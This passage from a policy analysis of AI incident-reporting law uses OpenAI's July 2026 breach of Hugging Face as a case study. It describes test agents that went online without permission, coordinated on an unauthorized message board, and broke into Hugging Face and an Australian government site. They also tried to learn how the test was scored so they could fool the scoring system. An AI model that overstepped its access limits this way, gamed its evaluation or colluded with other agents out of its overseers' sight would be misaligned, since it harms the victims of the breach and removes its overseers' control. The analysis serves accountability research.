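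Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. First they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. A legislative committee that received a report could question the developer about it at a public hearing.

The public gets an annual report instead, beginning in January 2027, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. There will probably be too few incidents for aggregation to work well, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and few events are likely to meet the act's definition. If there is only one incident in a year, any description detailed enough to be informative will let readers guess the company. Cal OES staff will be tempted to be vague, because the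 act requires anonymity but sets no minimum level of detail.

A journalist can still request a count of the reports, because the exemption covers the reports themselves. It probably doesn't cover Cal OES's instructions to developers, its contracts or its policy for passing reports to other agencies, though other exemptions may apply. Nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from publishing its own report, and the fullest accounts of the July breach came from OpenAI and the outside evaluators it invited.

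New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports. Where no more specific exemption applies, New York's Freedom of Information Law lets an agency withhold a company's commercial information only if disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to the company's competitive position. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar harm test for FOIA in 2019, so a requester may sometimes be able to get records from a New York agency that a federal agency could withhold.

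### What the federal bills would publish

Congress has several proposals for federal incident reporting, none of them law as of early December 2026. They differ in who would see what.

| Law or bill | Status | Who would get the individual reports | What the public would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Cal OES, which may share them with other officials | An anonymized annual report from 2027 |
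| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | State officials | Annual reports from the new office |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | The federal government, in confidence | An annual summary |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Proposed | The operators of a voluntary reporting system | A public incident database |

The FRONTIER Act would follow California's approach at the federal level, with confidential reports and an annual summary. Its 72-hour deadline would help officials respond, but customers might not read about a failure until a year later, when the developer may have already replaced the model.

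The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would also require notice to Congress. Members could then speak publicly in committee about what they learn, without the legal risk an agency employee would face. But the public couldn't rely on them to do so. FOIA doesn't apply to Congress, so a reporter couldn't use it to get the notice from a committee that chose to keep it private. A bill could solve this by requiring a short public version of each notice.

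Senator Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act has the most open provision, a public database of incidents. Oddly, the same bill gives the AI Risk Board broad grounds for closing its meetings, so people could look up an incident but be unable to attend the board's discussion of it. Reporting to the database would also be voluntary, so companies could leave out their most embarrassing failures, and a short list of incidents might reflect underreporting more than safety. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes a concern that the government's clearinghouse for software flaws could become a target because it would collect sensitive disclosures in one place. The same concern applies to incident databases, so a public one would need to keep the facts of an incident separate from any working exploit.

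In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to require uniform incident reports "with publicly available findings," according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). A developer writes its report within days of an incident, when it may still be wrong about the cause, but someone else can check the findings and publish them later. Legislators could keep the report confidential for a time and set a deadline for publishing the findings.

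### The European Union

Under the AI Act, the EU makes more of its rules public than the United States does, but it keeps companies' submissions about as confidential. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk," and it requires the Commission to publish a list of these models. Anyone can therefore see which models the strictest duties cover, information the American government has refused to disclose.

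Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay." The EU's voluntary code of practice, which many developers have signed, adds deadlines for a first report: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The code also asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers write these summaries themselves and can remove commercially sensitive details.

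Article 78 of the act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects, in particular, trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, and public and national security. The article doesn't ban all publication, because officials must also follow other EU and national law, including the law on access to documents.

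Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident may ask for a document the Commission holds, without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. It must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. If these exceptions cover only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. If the Commission refuses a request, the requester can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again, the requester can go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

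This law has a public-interest test for commercial information, which FOIA lacks, but EU judges have made it easier to withhold investigation files. In *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), about government subsidies to a German glassmaker, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may presume, without examining each document, that releasing anything from such a file would harm the investigation. The court later accepted similar presumptions for merger and cartel files. A requester can still argue that the presumption doesn't cover a particular document or that the public interest outweighs the harm, but has to do so without having read the document.

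No EU court appears to have decided whether the presumption covers files under the AI Act. The Commission has a good argument that it covers files from an investigation that could lead to a fine, because the act gives the company under investigation procedural rights and controls who sees the evidence, much as in a cartel case.

The argument is weaker for reports that a developer submits routinely. A requester could cite *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), which concerned a clinical study report that the company had submitted to the European Medicines Agency. When someone requested the report, PTC argued that such documents should be presumed confidential. The Court of Justice disagreed and let the agency release the report with limited redactions, because PTC had not shown how releasing particular passages would harm it. A dangerous-capability evaluation is similar in that it is also a safety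 study that a company gives to a regulator. Unlike a drug trial, it may contain information an attacker could use, which would justify more redactions.

A requester should probably ask for a specific evaluation report by name before any investigation begins, and offer to accept it without the test questions or the model's outputs. A request for "all documents" about an open case is more likely to trigger the presumption.

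### What the GovAI proposals would give the public

The September 2026 brief from GovAI, a research group, recommends that independent investigators examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses and share the lessons. Both proposals address gaps in SB 53. The act largely relies on developers to tell the state what happened in their own words, and its threshold excluded the July breach, the kind of near miss from which other developers had most to learn.

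Independent investigation would improve the evidence even if the public never saw it. An investigator with access to the logs could find that a developer had misjudged the cause of an incident. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, questioned Microsoft's account of how a key was stolen. The public would also have more reason to trust a conclusion from someone the developer didn't choose. How much more would depend on who appointed and paid the investigator, and on whether the investigator could legally compel the developer to hand over its records.

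A promise to share lessons is more ambiguous, because investigators could keep it by sending a confidential bulletin to five developers or by publishing a full report. The bulletin might prevent the next accident, but it would leave everyone else uninformed. Aviation does some of each. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and publishes a searchable database with the names removed, while the NTSB publishes detailed reports that name the airline. Removing names protects pilots because there are so many of them, but it would do little to protect one of a few frontier developers. AI investigators would more often have to choose between identifying the company and leaving out the facts that make the lesson useful.

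Investigators should usually name the company involved in an incident. Customers need to know whose safeguard failed, and a developer that has already reported to the government loses less from publicity than an individual pilot would. Near misses are harder because a company has more freedom to stay silent about an event that harmed nobody, and it may report fewer of them if each report leads to a headline. Investigators could wait to name the company in a near miss until it had fixed the problem, but name it immediately if it missed the deadline for the fix or had misled the public.

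A law based on the brief would also need to specify a minimum public record for each investigation, because "lessons" could otherwise mean a page of general advice. Within a fixed period, the investigator could publish the date of the incident, the developer and model, what went wrong, who was harmed, and whether an outside test had confirmed the fix. If the investigator decided not to open a case, it could publish that decision and a one-sentence explanation. These disclosures would give people requesting records specific facts to ask about, without requiring the release of the developer's original report.

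## A worked example using the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

A commission that held a hearing on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face could take nearly all its evidence in public. Only one of the eleven items in the example below needs a closed session, and several of the others are already public. But the public learned of those over several months, mostly from companies that chose what to disclose and when.

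### What happened and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it left out some of the safeguards in its commercial products. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. On July 8, some of them got online, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

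Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack that AI agents had run from start to finish. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to investigate, and on July 20 they found login details that Hugging Face recognized from the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on July 21.

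The direct harm seems to have been limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models and datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The technical report OpenAI published on August 26 was more damaging to the company because it showed that staff had seen warning signs since May.

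| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team sees an agent going online without permission | About May 26 | August |
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government website | June | September 23 |
| A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | June 27 | August 26 |
| A second alert leads OpenAI to take compromised software offline | July 5 | August |
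| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 |
| OpenAI connects the break-in to its own agents | July 20 | July 21 |

The public heard about the break-in within days but waited two months to hear about the June 27 alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated that alert as the main news in the report. On-call staff had traced the suspicious activity to a run of the same cyber test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the second alert, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed cyber testing on July 7, a day before agents got online again. OpenAI explained that the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood that the agents were communicating with one another. It conceded that some early signals could, in hindsight, have prompted a faster response.

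### The Australian breach

The Australian breach took much longer to become public. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

OpenAI learned of the suspected breach in mid-August but did not notify the Australian government until September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the only notice was an email to a generic government inbox (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," he said (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*).

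OpenAI apologized on September 29 and said it had waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. That is a poor reason to delay the first notice, because OpenAI could have sent a fuller one later. In the Hugging Face case, it had shared its suspicions within about a day. When OpenAI published its long report on the Hugging Face breach in late August, it already knew about the suspected Australian breaches but did not make them public.

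The Australian government was not especially quick either. Albanese told the public on September 23, thirteen days after the email arrived, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that internal emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra. *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, distinguishes incidents that OpenAI disclosed late because it had noticed them late from incidents it had chosen not to disclose. Someone questioning the company should ask about these separately, since noticing an incident late is a monitoring failure, while withholding it is a decision.

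### How the public learned what it knows

OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the breach may have fallen outside the state reporting laws. Much of the public record therefore comes from the two companies' own statements and from three outsiders to whom OpenAI gave access.

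The companies published a good deal. According to Fortune (2026), by July 29 Hugging Face had released a 23-page report and OpenAI had added a seven-point update to its first statement. OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages long, and Fortune (2026) gives the length of the outsiders' report as 91 pages. OpenAI also published a short summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

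On July 21 OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release," but a week later it said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Some officials apparently missed the correction. Announcing a joint demand by 15 states, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July.

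Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, conducted the outside inquiry with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices, where they read about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

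Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way.

The inquiry's members were candid about its narrow limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The members said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. In one such note, they reported that OpenAI, to protect intellectual property, had removed information about how it had trained and used the main model. They took no payment but used free computing credits that they valued at about $400,000.

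The limits on the inquiry's scope mattered more than the cuts. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or how the behavior had developed in training. Nearly all the data dated from July 7 or later, so the inquiry could not properly examine the decision of June 27. The members had so much to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyze the records. They warned that it made errors and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. A commission could at least use another developer's model.

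Two senators wrote to OpenAI in September. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, asked for answers to 16 questions by October 1. He objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios, and that the outside investigators had seen too little of what came before and after the attack (Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The second objection is easier to confirm because the investigators described the same limits. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied to both senators by pointing to its published report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

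California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued on November 16. In his complaint, he accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Xinhua reports that the state also alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office may have obtained the figure of more than 80 through a subpoena it served on September 30.

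OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The company neither confirmed nor disputed the count in the statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The count remains an allegation, but it is specific enough for a witness to confirm or deny easily.

### What remained unknown

By early December, these published accounts still left several important questions open:

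- Which incidents make up the alleged total of more than 80, and why had OpenAI disclosed some but not others?
- Who decided on June 27 that the test could continue, and what did they know at the time?
- How did training make the main model so persistent, and could other models behave the same way?
- Did OpenAI's safeguards and repairs work as it described? The outside inquiry did not check.
- Which other companies' accounts did the agents use? OpenAI counted four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face attack but left some of the companies unnamed.
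- Why did Australian government systems fail to notice the June breach?

In the complaint, Bonta blames OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" for the uncertainty about how far the problem extends (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). That may be unfair, since OpenAI probably published more than the law required. But a company that reports voluntarily chooses which questions to answer, and most of the questions on this list concern OpenAI's own conduct.

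### An invented hearing on the real facts

The hearing described here is invented. No such commission exists, and OpenAI has made none of these requests. The facts about the breach are real, except for one item marked as invented in the table.

Suppose a five-member federal commission covered by the Sunshine Act schedules a hearing in Washington for Thursday, December 17, 2026, from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. Witnesses from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR will testify. OpenAI's lawyers ask the commission to close the whole day because the evidence is "commercially and operationally sensitive" and the company is in litigation. The commission asks them to go through the evidence item by item.

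In the table, "edited" means that witnesses discuss the subject in public but leave out specified details. "Delayed" means that the commission receives the information privately in writing and publishes it on a set date.

| Item of evidence | Ground claimed | Is it made out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the alerts, detection and disclosure | Confidential commercial information | No. OpenAI has published them | Open |
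| Number of agents and messages | Confidential commercial information | No. The outside investigators published the counts, and OpenAI did not remove them | Open |
| Decision to test without the usual safeguards | Trade secret | No. OpenAI announced it on July 21 | Open |
| Decision on June 27 to let the test continue | Trade secret | No. A rival could not profit from knowing about it | Open |
| Details of an unpatched flaw in another company's software (invented) | Information that the software's maker gave in confidence | Yes. Attackers could use it now | Closed for 40 minutes, with a review 30 days after a fix |
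| Code that scores the cyber test | Confidential commercial information | Probably, for the code itself | Edited |
| The unreleased model's test results | Confidential commercial information | Yes, for detailed scores | Delayed for up to six months |
| Incidents that OpenAI has not disclosed | Confidential commercial information | Only for technical details that OpenAI keeps private | Edited |
| Names of other victims | Confidential commercial information | Doubtful | Edited |
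| Names of OpenAI staff | Personal privacy | Yes for junior staff, no for the executives in charge | Edited, with job titles |
| Company documents cited in California's lawsuit | Litigation | No. The commission is not a party to that case | Open, unless a court has sealed them |

Only 40 minutes of the six-hour hearing would be closed to the public. In the open part, OpenAI's witness would explain the June 27 decision and confirm or dispute the count of 80 incidents, neither of which requires secret information. For each undisclosed incident, the witness could give the date, a one-sentence description of what the agents did, and whether OpenAI had told the people affected.

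OpenAI's lawyers would probably object most to the last row, because California could use whatever the witness said. The litigation exemption doesn't cover that disadvantage to the company, but the lawyers can prepare the witness and ask the state court to protect particular documents.

### The three hardest decisions

**The unreleased model's detailed test results** would show rivals how far ahead OpenAI was and might hint at its future products. OpenAI disclosed that a different research model, which took part in the July activity on OpenAI's own systems, belonged to the same family as its next release. But the public also has a good reason to want the results. If the unreleased model was only slightly better than those on sale, customers' agents may soon be able to carry out the same kind of breach.

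OpenAI has shut the model down, so the usual solution of waiting until its release would keep these scores secret forever. The commission could instead publish them on a fixed date, June 17, 2027, or earlier if OpenAI releases a model that does as well on the same test. At the hearing, the witness could say roughly how much better the model did than GPT-5.6 Sol. This would give away little, because OpenAI has already called the model "even more capable."

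**The names of other victims.** OpenAI's report refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1." The agents used an account belonging to one of its users to store material during the attack. No one has shown that the company did anything wrong, and it may fear that publicity will drive away customers or attract more attackers. Victims that expect to be named may also be slower to help the next investigation.

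However, the legal grounds for closing the session are weak, because the privacy exemption doesn't cover companies and a company's name doesn't count as commercial information just because disclosing it might lose the company business. The commission can instead hold the session in public and ask witnesses to keep using the label, since the Sunshine Act gives the public a right to watch a meeting but not to hear every name. If someone later requested the underlying document under FOIA, the commission would need an exemption to withhold the name.

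The commission should still name a victim if customers lost data and nobody has told them. It should also name a victim that is a public body, as in Australia, because citizens have an interest in how well their government protects its systems and how quickly it reports a failure. In both cases the commission should warn the victim first and give it a few days to make its own announcement.

If the commission published the scoring code, later models might learn from their training data the information these agents attacked Hugging Face to get, and OpenAI and others would have to build a new test.

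The Sunshine Act has no exemption for protecting a test, so OpenAI has to argue that the code is confidential commercial information. That argument is reasonable under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "commercial," because OpenAI uses such tests to develop products, but weak under the Ninth Circuit's narrower reading. If the commission moved the hearing to San Francisco to be near the witnesses, a challenger could sue there, in the Ninth Circuit, and the decision to protect the code would be harder to defend.

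The public needs to know whether the test encouraged the agents to cheat, and little of this affects that question. Wijk and colleagues have already explained most of the answer in plain terms. They cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. They also found that the agents wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they got an answer. A witness could discuss both points in open session without showing any code.

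### The same evidence before the proposed AI Risk Board

Senator Warner's proposed AI Risk Board might well discuss an incident, though it would not hold incident hearings. If it discussed the same eleven items one at a time, the results for seven of them could change, because the Commerce Secretary could close any discussion that "involved" protected information.

| Item of evidence | Result at the commission | What the Secretary could do | Likely ground |
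|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on June 27 to let the test continue | Open | Close | OpenAI calls its incident procedures proprietary |
| Scoring code | Edited | Close the whole discussion | Proprietary business information |
| Unreleased model's test results | Delayed | Close, with no date for publication | Proprietary business information |
| Incidents not yet disclosed | Edited | Close | Threat information |
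| Names of other victims | Edited | Close | Threat information or proprietary business information |
| Names of staff | Edited | Close the discussion that mentions them | FOIA's privacy exemptions |
| Documents cited in the lawsuit | Open | Close | Proprietary business information |

The dates, agent counts and testing decision would probably stay public, because OpenAI would struggle to call them proprietary after publishing them or letting others do so. Details of the unpatched flaw would remain withheld, with a stronger legal basis than at the commission, because the bill covers sensitive vulnerabilities even if nobody supplied the details in confidence.

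The table shows the most that the Secretary could close. A Secretary who favored openness could reach the commission's results. But comparing the items one by one makes the clause look narrower than it is. A single session covering all eleven items would "involve" a vulnerability, so the Secretary could close the entire discussion to the public, including the dates that OpenAI published in August.

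### Mistakes the example exposes

Granting OpenAI's invented request to close the whole day would be the easiest mistake to make, because nobody would have to sort the evidence. It would have hidden more than five hours of testimony to protect the 40 minutes about the flaw. Officials are more likely to agree to such a request if questions about the flaw are scattered through the day, with one at 10:30 and another at 3:00. The chair can prevent this by assigning the flaw to one witness and one time slot before publishing the agenda.

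The June 27 decision to let the test continue after an alert shows how a company could present an embarrassing fact as a trade secret. The decision is probably the most embarrassing fact in the record for OpenAI, which kept it private for two months. But knowing about it would not help a competitor build a better model. If anything, the competitor would learn to respond to alerts more quickly. Some related details could be legitimate secrets, such as exactly what activity triggers an alert, which an attacker could use to avoid detection. The witness can leave those details out and still say who received the alert, what they understood and why they let the test continue.

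The remaining mistake is to withhold facts that anyone can look up. Redacting the number of agents from a transcript would protect nothing, since the figure has been on METR's website since August, and it would make readers doubt the necessary redactions. Before the hearing, a staff member could spend a day checking each secrecy claim against the companies' statements, the outside report and the California complaint.

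That check needs some judgment, because information can be public without being confirmed or suitable for broadcast. The count of more than 80 incidents is public only as an allegation, so the commission would still learn something by asking OpenAI to confirm it under oath. OpenAI's public report also describes parts of the attack in technical detail. The commission has no reason to treat those passages as secret, but a witness doesn't need to read them aloud on a livestream.
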